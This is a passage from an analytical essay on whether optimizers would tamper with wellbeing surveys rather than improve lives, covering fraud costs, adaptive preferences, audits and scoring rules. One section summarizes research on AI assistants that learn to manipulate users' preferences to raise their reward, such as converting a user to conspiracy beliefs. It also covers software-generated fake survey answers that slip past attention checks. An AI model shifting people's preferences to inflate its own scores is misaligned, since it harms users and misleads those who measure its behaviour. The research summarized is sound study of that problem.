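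They also object that nobody can reproduce the central claims because Westwood withheld code. Westwood did publish the code that generates the answers, and withheld only the part that submits them to a survey platform, to prevent misuse. That precaution is reasonable, but it makes it harder for others to test whether the program would survive in a real panel.

The five critics' main objection is sound, even though two of them have had ties to Prolific (one as an employee, the other as a former adviser) and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the group's reply. Five cents is the price of an answer from somebody who already has an account in the sample, and nobody in this exchange has measured the cost of getting an account there. Westwood does not claim that synthetic respondents dominate online panels. He cites an industry estimate that 31% of raw survey responses are fraudulent,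 but that figure covers every kind of fraud, and survey companies remove some of it before publishing.

An insider who can edit the data file, such as an analyst, can change 104 answers without creating a single account.

### When happiness becomes a policy goal

Gallup had nothing to gain from a low score, and most people who fake survey answers do it for the payment. But a government with a happiness target has a direct interest in the answers. *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (2008), by the economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer, argues against having governments maximize measured happiness, partly because that goal would distort incentives.

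Frey and Stutzer (2012), in *The use of happiness research for public policy*, assume that politicians are as self-interested as anyone else and want to win the next election. Much other research on happiness assumes that politicians want to make people happy and only need to know how. A higher happiness index helps self-interested politicians whether or not people are happier, so they have a reason to manipulate it.

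Citizens' incentives change as well. Frey and Stutzer see no reason for people to answer strategically as long as the survey isn't tied to a specific policy goal. Once the index becomes the goal, people may choose their answers to influence policy. Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, conclude that the public can then no longer trust the index to reflect people's true happiness. Stutzer (2019), in *Happiness and Public Policy*, repeats both concerns.

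Some citizens' strategic answers could work against the government, though. Residents who expect more funding for unhappy towns have a reason to understate their satisfaction, and so do people who want the governing party to lose. These answers make the index less accurate, but they could also make it harder to raise.

*Happiness and Public Policies* (2022) adds that governments can distort a happiness index more easily than material indicators such as gross national product. That seems plausible, because statisticians can compare reported output with tax records and company accounts but have nothing comparable for a person's statement that their life is a 7. According to the paper, constitutional rules could reduce the distortion but not eliminate it.

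These arguments about incentives don't establish how often or how much governments manipulate wellbeing data. The reports from Jiangsu fit them well, because the province made the survey important and local officials apparently responded by coaching residents. But a few cases in one Chinese province are a weak basis for predicting what would happen in a country with an independent statistical office and a free press.

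Frey and Stutzer would rather use happiness research to choose good institutions. For example, people in Swiss cantons with stronger rights to propose and vote on laws report higher life satisfaction, other things being equal. Researchers can learn this from surveys without giving any official a reason to want a higher average satisfaction score.

### Access, coordination, repetition and exposure

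Someone who already has access to a survey or its respondents can change answers for a few cents each, or by adding ten seconds to each interview. Gallup could rearrange its questionnaire because it owned the survey, while a ministry would have to persuade or control the company that runs it. The officials in Shiqiao did not know whom the interviewers would call, so they had to prepare whole villages, though the survey would reach only a small share of the residents. If access costs F and the optimizer uses it to change m answers at c each, each changed answer costs F/m + c. With c at five cents, m at 104 and an invented F of $50,000, each false answer costs about $481.

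Manipulation is harder to hide when it involves more people, because any of them might talk. Changing the order of the questions takes perhaps five people. If each has a 1 in 200 chance of telling a reporter, the chance that at least one does is about 2.5%. If 1,000 households are coached and each has the same chance of talking, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.995^1000, or more than 99%. Coaching or bribing that many households is therefore likely to become public even if almost everybody keeps quiet.

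The optimizer also has to repeat the work. Gallup interviewed different people every day, so the political questions lowered the average only while interviewers kept asking them. Repeating the questions is easy because interviewers reuse the questionnaire anyway, but a town that pays for answers has to pay again at the next survey.

A yearly growth target makes manipulation even harder to repeat. Taking out the political questions would raise the score once, by up to 0.6 points, and add nothing the year after. Shiqiao's officials would have had little room for a second increase, because residents who have already said 95 can go up by only 5 points. If the officials stopped coaching people, the score would fall back and they would have to explain why.

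Sudden changes also help outsiders notice a problem. Gallup's analysts became suspicious because the score jumped when the questions changed, and they confirmed the cause within three months by leaving the political questions out of half the interviews. That check cost almost nothing, but it requires control of the questionnaire. Outside researchers usually lack that control and have to rely on the published series, where a slow change is much harder to spot. If a survey company had removed the political questions from a tenth of its interviews each month, the average would have risen by 0.06 points a month, about as much as Deaton expected the whole financial crisis to lower it.

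## When does changing a person's outlook count as improving their life?

Treating a person's depression and coaching them to give a higher rating can both raise their score without changing their income or home. Treatment plausibly makes their life better, while coaching is clearly tampering. Suppose a man who lives alone in a damp flat rates his life 4 out of 10, and an optimizer is trying to raise that rating to 6. The table lists six ways to do this, roughly in order of how much else they change.

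| Method | His circumstances | How he feels | How he judges his life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat his depression | May improve later, if he sees friends or works again | Better, perhaps for years | Less bleakly |
| Teach him gratitude | Same | Better while he keeps up the habit | He notices good things he had overlooked |
| Lower his expectations | Same | Less disappointed | By a lower standard |
| Persuade him that his lot is good | Same | Perhaps better | With new beliefs, true or false |
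| Give him a mood-raising drug before the interview | Same | Better for a few hours | More kindly until the drug wears off |
| Coach his answer | Same | Same | Same |

Lowering his expectations is not the same as rescaling, because he really would feel less disappointed.

Premise 2 of the cost argument, that lasting real gains are expensive, depends on whether changing a person's outlook counts as improving their life. The British course that worked on people's outlook seemed far cheaper per WELLBY than lottery prizes in Sweden. If a better outlook makes a better life, improvement can be cheap even in rich countries; otherwise, the course was a cheap form of tampering.

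Preference utilitarians, who judge actions by how well they satisfy people's preferences, face a similar choice. As Zinke explains in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, they can change the facts to fit a preference or change the preference to fit the facts, and sometimes changing the preference seems right.

### Feelings and judgements

The Happier Lives Institute's *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) divides mental states into feelings, desires and judgements. An answer to a life satisfaction question reports a judgement. Hedonists, who hold that wellbeing consists only of pleasure and the absence of pain, care about that judgement only as evidence of how someone feels. They would say that the first two methods in the table improve the man's life, and that lowering his expectations does too if he really is less disappointed. Some philosophers hold that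 wellbeing consists in life satisfaction itself. On their view, his life goes better, at least for a while, whenever he sincerely comes to judge it more favourably.

The drug is awkward for hedonists because the good mood is real. Suppose it makes the man feel one point better for three hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so his average for the year rises by about 0.0003 points. If an analyst takes his higher answer to represent the whole year, the score overstates his gain by a factor of about 2,900. A hedonist can therefore accept that the drug did him a little good and still say that using it before an interview is tampering.

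### Contentment with very little

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen accepts that happiness is part of a good life, but denies that it is the only part. *The Standard of Living* (Sen, 1985) describes a person who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made satisfied. It is hard to believe that this person is doing well just because they are content.

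Counting satisfied desires instead of happiness doesn't solve the problem. People without hope stop wanting what they expect never to get, so a "battered slave" or a "tamed housewife" may have few desires, all of them satisfied. Their contentment doesn't show that they no longer value what they lack because, as Sen points out, a person can learn to be happy without something they still value.

Sen would look at what people can do and be, such as whether they are well nourished or can appear in public without shame. By that standard, the man in the damp flat gains little from lower expectations, but treatment for depression could enable him to do things he had given up. Somebody must then decide how much each ability matters, because one life may have better health and another more freedom.

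In *Sour grapes* (1982), the social and political theorist Jon Elster asked utilitarians whether satisfying wants is enough when people adapt their wants to what they can get. In the fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour, a change Elster calls adaptive preference formation. If only satisfied wants matter, keeping the grapes from the fox does no harm, since the fox doesn't want them. But the fox thinks they are sour only because they are out of reach, so its preference can't justify withholding them. Similarly, a landlord couldn't justify leaving a flat damp by pointing out that the tenant had stopped wanting a dry one.

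Elster did not object to character planning, in which people knowingly adjust their wishes to what they can have. A man who decides after an injury to care less about running and more about chess seems to be living sensibly. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) argues that Elster never found a satisfactory way to distinguish this man from the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster called the fox's change "purely causal", but deliberate changes have causes too. The problem can't be that the change is unconscious either, because people rarely choose to feel hungry or sleepy, and those desires aren't suspect.

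Colburn proposes checking for covert influence, which occurs when a preference's real explanation would no longer hold if the person knew about it. The fox can't keep believing that it dislikes the grapes for their sourness once it realizes that it calls them sour because they are out of reach. The injured man can know exactly why he took up chess and still prefer it. Bovens, in *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992), tests for coherence instead, arguing that only character planning leaves a person with preferences that fit together. A tenant who calls his own damp flat good but would turn down any other damp flat probably resembles the fox.

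### The experience machine and the forged letters

Bostrom's story of electrodes in the brain's pleasure centers has a well-known philosophical predecessor. In *The Experience Machine*, Robert Nozick (1974) imagines a device that can give people any experience they like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they unknowingly float in a tank. He asks whether we would plug in for life, and expects most of us to refuse. He argues that we want to do things as well as feel that we are doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality that people did not construct.

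In 1989, Nozick gave a less futuristic example of a happy life in which friends only pretend to admire a person's work and a spouse is secretly unfaithful. Few parents would wish that life for their child. Suppose an optimizer raises the lonely man's answer from 4 to 6 by forging affectionate letters from his estranged son. His pleasure is real and his answer is sincere, but he wants his son to love him, and the letters only make him believe that his son does.

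Nozick's thought experiment is about whether life in the machine would be the best life. He leaves open whether it would be better than a terrible one, and he accepts that short visits might be harmless or even useful. Someone can therefore refuse to plug in for life without thinking that an evening's artificial good mood is worthless.

Hedonists can also question the intuition. The philosopher Fred Feldman suggests that people reject the deceived life because they can't really imagine the deception lasting, since in practice the victim would probably find out and be miserable. This is a reasonable concern about the example, but many people would refuse such a life for their children even with a guarantee that nobody would find out.

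Wayne Sumner, another philosopher, tried to keep happiness at the center of wellbeing while excluding cases like these. Petersen (2008), in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, explains that Sumner equates wellbeing with "authentic happiness", which must be both informed and autonomous. Happiness is informed if the person wouldn't judge their life differently after learning the truth about the things that matter to them. The autonomy requirement rules out satisfaction produced by indoctrination or exploitation. Happiness based on the forged letters may not be informed, and the happiness of Sen's contented poor person isn't autonomous.

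Sumner lets people decide for themselves how much a deception matters. Once the man learns about the letters, he may call those months a farce, or he may say they were good anyway, and neither answer is wrong. The optimizer's evaluator can't know which he would say without telling him, and telling him would end the deception and probably his happiness.

Thomas Søbirk Petersen objects that the information requirement gives strange results for suffering. Imagine that a stranger holds a gun to your head, counts to ten and walks away. The gun was a toy, and you would have run off if you had known. Sumner's theory implies that your terror did not lower your wellbeing, because it rested on a false belief. Petersen also finds it unclear which of a person's later, informed assessments should count. If the man calls the letters a farce in March and is glad of them by June, Sumner needs a way to choose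 between the two assessments.

### When an optimizer can choose its judge

The same difficulty arises when people score AI systems. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a woman named Alice who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling truly satisfied, though this outcome might have horrified her at the start.

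In their model, a person can be in one of several states of mind, each with its own reward function, which assigns points to the system's actions. Those actions can also change the person's state of mind. In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Ordinary Bob gives 10 points to doing nothing and −100 to showing him conspiracy theories. Seeing them makes him a believer, who gives 100 points to showing him more and −100 to doing nothing. If the system then does nothing, he becomes ordinary Bob again.

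Let R be the points for the action a_t at step t, and θ the state of mind that does the judging. The total over H steps could be any of these:

- earlier preferences: Σ R(a_t; θ_0)
- preferences at the time: Σ R(a_t; θ_t)
- later preferences: Σ R(a_t; θ_H)
- idealized preferences: Σ R(a_t; θ*), where θ* is whichever state the designer considers correct

Over ten steps, the scores come out as follows.

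| Who judges | Never show conspiracy theories | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 100 | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 100 | 800 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 | 1,000 |
| Idealized Bob, if he agrees with ordinary Bob | 100 | −1,000 |
| Idealized Bob, if he agrees with the believer | −1,000 | 1,000 |

Scoring each step by the preferences Bob has at that step rewards the system for converting him. The system loses 100 points on the first step and gains 100 on every later one. Conversion becomes the higher-scoring choice at three steps, with a total of 100 compared with 30 for not converting him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for people with two possible states of mind. If a change is irreversible and the person would give higher average scores after it than they ever could before, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the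 change.

People answering a yearly life satisfaction survey also judge their lives by their current standards. An optimizer that maximizes total WELLBYs over many years therefore has a similar incentive to change those standards, even if doing so lowers satisfaction in the first year.

Going by people's earlier preferences can trap them, even though it seems safer. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of Charlie, who approves of his own unhealthy thought patterns. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that follows his original ambition pushes him into that life and keeps him there.

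Idealized preferences would settle the matter if we knew what they were, but we can't infer them from the model. Carroll and colleagues show this by keeping Bob's numbers and changing the story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and she doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. After exercising, she is glad of the nudges and wants more, even for times when she is tired. The mathematics is identical, yet many people who want the system to leave Bob alone would want it to nudge Diana. Similarly, a person with depression who refuses treatment and is later grateful for it could have exactly the same scores as a person whom propaganda has made content, though the first resembles Diana and the second resembles Bob.

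A cautious designer could allow a system to act only if the person would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing, in every state of mind they might reach. This rule protects Bob, but it also forbids the trainer from nudging Diana. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each one either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, note that a system that can easily influence people will often have an incentive to change them, while for a system with little power over people, changing them may not be worth the effort.

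### Three tests and where they fail

Asking whether a person would endorse a change if they understood it doesn't always show whether the change would improve their life. The test works for the man, who would probably reject the forged letters and approve of learning gratitude. But Colburn discusses an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman of a woman whose upbringing has taught her to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and wishes she had no such disobedient feelings. She would endorse a treatment that removed them, even though it would complete her oppression. The test can also reject real help, because someone with severe depression may believe that they don't deserve to feel better. An evaluator who asks them again after treatment gets a different answer, but approval after a change doesn't show that the change was good, since believers in conspiracy theories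 also approve of their own conversion.

Another test is whether the change lasts after the survey ends. This correctly excludes the drug and the coached answer. But the effects of lifelong indoctrination also last, so the test wrongly counts Sen's contented poor person as better off. It also excludes pain relief that wears off the same evening, which may still be worth having for a dying patient. Elster considered a subtler version, in which a farm worker moves to the city and comes to prefer it. If the worker prefers the city because of something learned there, moving back won't undo the preference, whereas resignation to city life would fade. But addiction can also be irreversible, so a lasting change isn't always a sign of learning.

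The third test is whether the change works through reasons. Carroll and colleagues observe that people are generally aware when someone is trying to persuade them, whereas covert influence gives them no chance to resist. Subliminal advertising fails this test, and so do the forged letters, which only appear to give the man a reason. Antidepressants also fail if they lift his mood without giving him any new reason to be satisfied. True reasons can also mislead. An official could tell the man, accurately, that most people in the world are poorer than he is, without mentioning that he is entitled to a dry flat.

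Under Colburn's test for covert influence, antidepressants would still count as improving a patient's life, since the patient can know why their mood has improved and still feel better. A sugar pill that relieves depression only as long as the patient believes it is a drug would fail the test. However, Colburn's account is about how people come to value things, and a better mood need not change what a person values.

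Combining the tests doesn't help much. Requiring a change to pass all three would rule out antidepressants, while requiring it to pass only one would let an optimizer make people content with deprivation. Under the cost argument, coached answers can still count as tampering, because they change nothing about the man's life, feelings or judgement. Lowering his expectations would change something real, and whether that was tampering depends on which theory of wellbeing is right.

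## When does a cost-minimizing optimizer tamper, and what would change its choice?

A cost-minimizing optimizer tampers with wellbeing reports when the savings exceed the expected loss from getting caught. In a country of 10 million people, raising the published average by half a point might cost $7 through false survey answers, but at least $125 million through better lives. Well-designed targets alone can't close a gap that large. Independent checks increase the expected loss from tampering, and evidence from a Chinese reform suggests that officials respond to them.

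### A survey of 1,000 people in a country of 10 million

Suppose a country's average life satisfaction is 6.0, and its government wants to publish 6.5 for one year. The score comes from an online survey of 1,000 people. Adding 143 false answers of 10 would raise the average by 4 × 143 / 1,143, or about half a point. Westwood puts the price of a software-generated answer at five cents, so the false answers would cost about $7.

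Raising everybody's life satisfaction by half a point for a year would produce 5 million WELLBYs. They would cost $125 million at StrongMinds' cost of $25 each, or $43 billion at $8,691 each, the highest cost in the Happier Lives Institute's review.

If the government knows who is in the sample, it can instead help only those 1,000 people, which takes 500 WELLBYs.

| Way to publish 6.5 | What it takes | Cost |
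|---|---|---|
| Add false answers | 143 answers | $7 |
| Help only the people surveyed | 500 WELLBYs | $12,500 to $4.3 million |
| Help everyone | 5 million WELLBYs | $125 million to $43 billion |

Even at the lower price, helping everyone costs about 17.5 million times as much as adding false answers. This is because helping only the people surveyed costs about 1,750 times as much as faking the same rise, and the population is 10,000 times as large as the sample.

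Improving lives costs more in a larger population, but tampering doesn't unless the survey sample also grows. In a country of 100 million people, improvement would cost ten times as much, but 143 false answers would still be enough if the survey stayed the same size. Enlarging the survey would do little to prevent tampering. Even if the government surveyed everyone in the original country of 10 million, tampering would take only 1.43 million false answers and cost about $71,000.

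Most of these prices don't transfer from one country to another. The $25 figure comes from group therapy for people with depression, mainly in Uganda and Zambia, and the $8,691 figure comes from a British school program. A rich country could therefore buy little at $25, while a poor country would not need to pay $8,691.

The $125 million is also too low for any country. It would pay for about 2.8 million courses of therapy, enough to treat more than a quarter of the population, but far fewer people are likely to have depression. The $25 also counts benefits over several years, while the government wants its half point within one year. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *Our Top Charities are still on top*, StrongMinds aimed to raise $12 million for 2026, less than a tenth of what this plan would need.

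The five-cent figure applies only to online panels, and only to someone who already has accounts in the sample. If the statistical office phones people instead, the government might have to bribe them. Officials in Shiqiao reportedly promised about $290 for an answer that was perhaps 2.5 points too high on a scale from 0 to 10. At that price, bribing 200 of the 1,000 respondents would cost $58,000, which is more than helping all 1,000 would cost at $25 per WELLBY. Where help is that cheap, a government that knew who was in the sample might prefer to help those people. Even the bribes, though, would cost less than a two-thousandth of what it would cost to help the whole population.

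The Happier Lives Institute says it gives no confidence intervals in its review because many evaluations lack them, and because they would capture only statistical uncertainty, not doubts about whether the evidence applies to the charity. But even if one of the prices were wrong by a factor of 100, false answers would cost far less than helping everyone.

Changing the questionnaire can be cheaper still. Gallup's political questions lowered Americans' ladder answers by about 0.6 points. Based on the Swedish lottery study, raising life satisfaction by that much would take a prize of about $840,000 per person, or $840 million for the 1,000 people Gallup phoned each day. Gallup could get the same rise by dropping the questions. The comparison is rough because it extrapolates far from a small effect and applies a result about Swedish life satisfaction to an American ladder question. The lottery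 winners' gain also lasted for years, while the political questions affected people for minutes, but a survey taken that day would show the same rise either way.

### When each point costs more than the last

Let p_I be the price of raising the national average by one point through improvement, and p_T the price through tampering. An optimizer that wants a rise of Δ points and tampers for t of them pays

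p_T × t + p_I × (Δ − t)

If improvement and tampering each have a constant price per point, p_I and p_T, the optimizer saves p_I − p_T on each point it gains by tampering instead of improvement. It therefore uses only the cheaper method, even if the difference is one dollar per point.

In practice, each method tends to get more expensive as the optimizer uses it more. Cheap opportunities to improve lives run out, and further tampering requires involving more people or making less plausible changes. The optimizer then uses both methods, in amounts that make the next point of reported wellbeing cost the same either way.

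Suppose raising reported wellbeing by improving lives initially costs $100 million per point, and this rate rises by $20 million for every tenth of a point gained that way. Tampering initially costs $20 million per point, but its rate rises by $60 million for every tenth of a point. The cheapest way for the optimizer to gain half a point is to get 0.225 points from tampering and 0.275 from improvement, at which point both rates have reached $155 million per point. This costs about $55 million in total, compared with $75 million for improvement alone and $85 million for tampering alone.

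More than half of the rise is real, even though tampering started at a fifth of the price of real improvement. But this depends on tampering becoming expensive before the optimizer reaches its target. In the online survey, the 143rd false answer costs five cents, the same as the first, so a government that already had the accounts would buy no improvement.

A cost-minimizing optimizer will avoid tampering entirely only if the first bit of tampering costs more than the last bit of improvement it needs to reach its target. An ambitious target makes this harder to ensure, because the last bit of improvement then costs more.

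### What getting caught has to cost

Suppose the optimizer faces a probability q that someone detects the tampering, and loses F if that happens. With constant prices, tampering for Δ points pays only if

Δ × (p_I − p_T) > q × F

In the country of 10 million, improvement costs $250 million per point at the lower price, and tampering costs almost nothing. Suppose q is 10% and F is equivalent to $50 million, so the expected loss is $5 million. A fraud of 0.01 points saves only $2.5 million, so it isn't worth the risk. A fraud of 0.02 points breaks even, and one of half a point saves $125 million, 25 times the expected loss.

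A fixed penalty therefore deters small frauds better than large ones. An official who would lose their job over any fraud has little reason to keep it small. If the chance of detection stayed at 10%, deterring the half-point fraud would take a penalty of at least $1.25 billion.

If the penalty instead grows in proportion to the fraud, Δ cancels out and the same penalty rate deters frauds of every size. Nian (2023) uses a proportional penalty in *Curbing Bureaucratic Information Manipulation* to model officials who overstate economic growth. Nian notes that punishments for official misconduct in China usually don't rise faster than the offense and may rise more slowly, which would make large frauds relatively attractive.

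But large frauds are often easier to notice, which favors smaller ones. Suppose the chance of detection is Δ², or 25% for half a point but only 1% for a tenth of a point, and the penalty is equivalent to $1 billion. The half-point fraud now has an expected loss of $250 million, twice what it saves. A fraud of 0.125 points still saves $31 million for an expected loss of $16 million, so the optimizer would gain 0.125 points by tampering and the rest by improving lives.

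If the auditor added a random spot check that catches 2% of all frauds, whatever their size, committing fraud would cost the optimizer another $20 million in expectation, and no fraud would be worthwhile. Looking for suspicious jumps limits large frauds and random checks discourage small ones, so an auditor who does both can deter fraud even with a fairly low chance of detecting it.

In practice, many optimizers wouldn't pay for improvement at any of these prices. A minister with no budget has to choose between tampering and missing the target, so he weighs the penalty against what hitting the target is worth to him. If the reward is a promotion, which is worth far less than $125 million, a modest penalty could be enough to deter him. Ministers are also more cautious about tampering than the price gap suggests, because they spend public money on improvement but risk their own careers by tampering.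 A machine has no career to lose, so F is zero unless its designers build a penalty into its objective.

### Scoring rules that reward improvement

A government could also try to change the optimizer's choice by designing the target better. Research on strategic classification examines how people respond to a scoring rule when they can either improve themselves or game the score. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019) worked out when such a rule can lead people to improve.

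In the paper's main example, a teacher grades a student on a test and on homework. The student can raise both marks by studying, or raise just one by cheating on the test or copying the homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. If only the test counts, cheating is the best use of an hour. But to match an hour of studying on both marks, the student would need 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in all. The teacher can therefore make studying the best choice by counting both marks.

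If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, the student could match an hour of studying in 48 minutes. No grading scheme that rewards higher marks would then get the student to study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in general, a rule can't induce an action if the agent can replace it with others that take less total effort and score at least as well. When no such replacement exists, a simple weighted sum of the marks is enough to induce the action.

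For an optimizer that can improve lives or tamper with each measure separately, the condition for inducing pure improvement is

r_1 + r_2 + … + r_k ≥ 1

where r_i is the number of points a dollar of improvement adds to measure i, divided by the number a dollar of tampering adds. With only one measure, improvement must be at least as cheap as tampering. Each further measure helps if better lives raise it and the optimizer has to tamper with it separately.

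Adding measures could work when tampering and improvement cost similar amounts, but in the survey example they don't. Even if a government could help just the 1,000 people surveyed, r would be 1/1,750 for each measure, so it would take about 1,750 separate measures to make improvement worthwhile. However, the agent in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model gives up only effort and never gets caught, so the model leaves out the possibility that a second measure can expose tampering with the first.

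Another approach is to expect some gaming and set a stricter pass mark. In *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve*, Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues (2022) consider a bank whose applicants take the cheapest action that gets them a loan. If gaming raises scores the most per dollar, the bank can raise its cutoff by as much as applicants are willing to fake. It will then approve only creditworthy people, but it gives up the chance to encourage others to become creditworthy. Similarly, a funder that wanted regions to reach a wellbeing score of 6.5 might require 7.0 because it expected every region to inflate its score by half a point. It would then fail an honest region that had reached 6.5.

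Repeated tests make improvement more attractive, because a real gain can count more than once. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, model an agent that moves up or down through a series of tests. They prove that it never improves, however the tests are designed, if

(1 − βγ) × c⁺ > c⁻

Here c⁺ is the cost of raising the score by one unit through improvement, and c⁻ is the cost of doing so through gaming. The agent values next period's reward at a fraction β of this period's, and a fraction γ of each improvement survives until then. The effect of gaming does not last, so the agent incurs its cost again at every test.

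Hedonic adaptation lowers γ, the share of a gain in life satisfaction that survives each year. Suppose an optimizer values next year at 95% of this year. If a gain halves every year, βγ is 0.475, and the optimizer will never improve lives if tampering costs less than about 53% as much. If 98% of the gain survives each year, that threshold falls to 7%. With a single test, the threshold would be 100%, so the optimizer would never improve lives if tampering were any cheaper.

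These are large reductions, but tampering in the survey example costs only about 0.06% as much as helping the people surveyed. The optimizer could choose improvement there only if βγ were at least 0.9994. It would have to weight the distant future almost as heavily as the present, and people would have to barely adapt to improvements in their lives.

When gaming takes somewhat more effort, the agent's choice depends on the pass marks. If a mark is too high, Huang and colleagues' agent games or gives up. It may also game when the mark is too low, because reaching a higher level brings opportunities that help it improve later without effort. Under mild conditions, a well-chosen series of rising marks can lead the agent to any level by improving rather than gaming. In *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026), the same three researchers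 similarly find that small increases in difficulty can make an agent that never games better off in the long run than one that never improves. An agent that looks only one step ahead still games whenever gaming takes less effort than improving.

Small improvement targets are hard to use with a wellbeing survey. If answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of 1,000 answers has a margin of error of about 0.12 points. Whether the survey showed a gain of 0.05 points in a year would depend mostly on luck.

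Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, are more optimistic about strict standards. In their model, improvement costs more than manipulation but is likely to raise the score further. A firm that anticipates manipulation sets a stricter threshold, and more people then choose improvement because manipulation is less likely to get them over it. In Huang and colleagues' model, only the agent's willingness to bear the cost limits how much it games, so a very high threshold doesn't have this effect. Either assumption can fit a wellbeing score, depending on how the score is manipulated. Coaching can raise answers only so far, because people who already answer 9 out of 10 can add only one point, so a strict target might discourage it, but an analyst who edits the data file can reach any target at no extra cost.

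### China's statistics audits

Evidence on how real officials respond to checks comes mostly from economic data. Chinese counties calculate their own GDP, and the leaders whose careers depend on economic growth also control the local statistics bureau. According to Nian, these leaders can order the bureau to invent numbers or ask firms to overstate their income.

In May 2009, China's National Bureau of Statistics began a campaign against such manipulation. In 2005 it had set up survey teams in 40% of counties to collect data on prices, incomes and grain. These teams now also checked local statistics and reported manipulation to Beijing. Penalties ranged from a warning to dismissal, and leaders could face punishment for failing to notice serious distortion even if nobody could prove they had ordered it.

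Nian compared counties with and without teams, using data on 1,779 counties from 2005 to 2018. Nian estimated manipulation as the amount by which reported GDP growth exceeded the growth predicted from night lights seen from space. After the reform, manipulation fell by 0.58 percentage points more in counties with teams than in the others. That is 5.3% of average reported growth, so a county that would have reported 11% growth reported about 10.4%.

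The reform probably caused the drop. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2009, and there was no comparable drop in 2005, when the teams arrived but had no power to check anyone. Most of the teams grew out of earlier ones that the bureau had assigned to counties at random in 1984. Nian used that random assignment as a further test and got similar results.

The response also fits the inequality above. It was weaker among leaders with more to gain from promotion, and in places with poor institutions, where a team might collude with the officials it was checking. The teams' independence seems to have mattered a great deal. Local bureaus were also supposed to detect manipulation, but they depended on local leaders for jobs and money. Nian also cites research showing that independent auditors improved the finances of Italian municipalities, while auditors chosen by the mayors did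 not.

The abstract of the 2024 version of Nian's *Curbing Bureaucratic Information Manipulation* attributes the fall in manipulation to officials' concern for their reputations. Some of the officials' effort apparently moved from manipulation to the economy. Their annual reports put more emphasis on attracting business and reforming markets, bank lending expanded, and more firms opened. But the growth of night lights hardly changed, so it's unclear whether the extra effort made the economy grow faster. The reports didn't put more emphasis on social welfare, as one would expect if officials worked harder only on what counted toward their score.

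The study can't show how much manipulation remained. Earlier inspections don't seem to have stopped it. *Between State and Peasant* (2009) reports that national inspections found over 50,000 violations of China's statistics law in 1989, and more than 60,000 in both 1994 and 1997. Inspectors may have looked harder in the later years, but these counts provide no evidence that inspections discouraged officials.

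Economic data are also easier to check than wellbeing data. Nian used the night lights as a check, and *Juking the Stats?* (Wallace, 2014) compares GDP with electricity production, which normally moves closely with it but attracts less political attention. Wallace argues that officials are more likely to manipulate sensitive figures at sensitive times. Life satisfaction has no equally close substitute, so an auditor would have to rely more on inspecting the survey itself.

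### Hidden samples

An optimizer that doesn't know whom the interviewers will contact can't help, coach or frighten only those people. Suppose coaching costs $1 per person. With a list of the sample, the government in the example would pay $1,000. Without the list, it would have to coach all 10 million people for $10 million, and someone would almost certainly reveal the scheme. Hiding the sample therefore removes most of the advantage the optimizer gets from a small sample.

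Kleinberg and Raghavan warn that secrecy about how an evaluator scores people is not a robust defense, because outsiders can learn the rule by watching its decisions, and insiders have an unfair advantage. A random sample is easier to protect if the survey team draws a new one each year, because last year's list doesn't help anyone predict this year's. But someone on the team still has the current list and could sell it.

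Respondents also learn they are in the sample when the interviewer calls, so an official can promise money to anyone who gets a call, as reportedly happened in Shiqiao. Such a promise works less well if the survey, like a secret ballot, gives people no proof of their answers, because they can then take the money and answer honestly.

Hiding the sample doesn't stop an analyst from editing the file, and it may not keep false respondents out of an online panel that anyone can join. Questions designed to catch them are no longer much use, since Westwood's program passed standard attention checks in 99.8% of 6,000 trials. Westwood recommends recruiting by address or interviewing face to face, and making panel companies disclose how often they verify their members and how many surveys each member may take. Verifying identity would help, but it raises privacy concerns and can't guarantee that the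 verified person answers the questions.

How many survey responses are written by AI may depend heavily on which company collects them. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that checked about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies and found that fewer than 1% contained text a human probably hadn't written. At a 13th company, around 16% of 400 responses did. The panel company Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool, so it had an interest in showing that good panels are safe.

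### Random question order

A survey team can randomly vary which questions come before the life satisfaction question, as Gallup did, then measure the order's effect and correct for it. Deaton argued that researchers need to develop and test methods for controlling these effects before they can compare national wellbeing across countries or over time.

Randomizing the order costs almost nothing, but detecting small effects takes a large sample. With 500 people in each half and a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between the halves has a margin of error of about 0.25 points. That is small enough to detect an effect of 0.6 points but not one of 0.1. Detecting the smaller effect would take more than 6,000 people, and most national surveys would have to combine several years of data to reach that number.

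It also protects only against the orders the team decides to vary. An optimizer that controls the questionnaire could put a flattering question first in every version, so someone else should choose the questions and publish them in advance.

### Independent surveys

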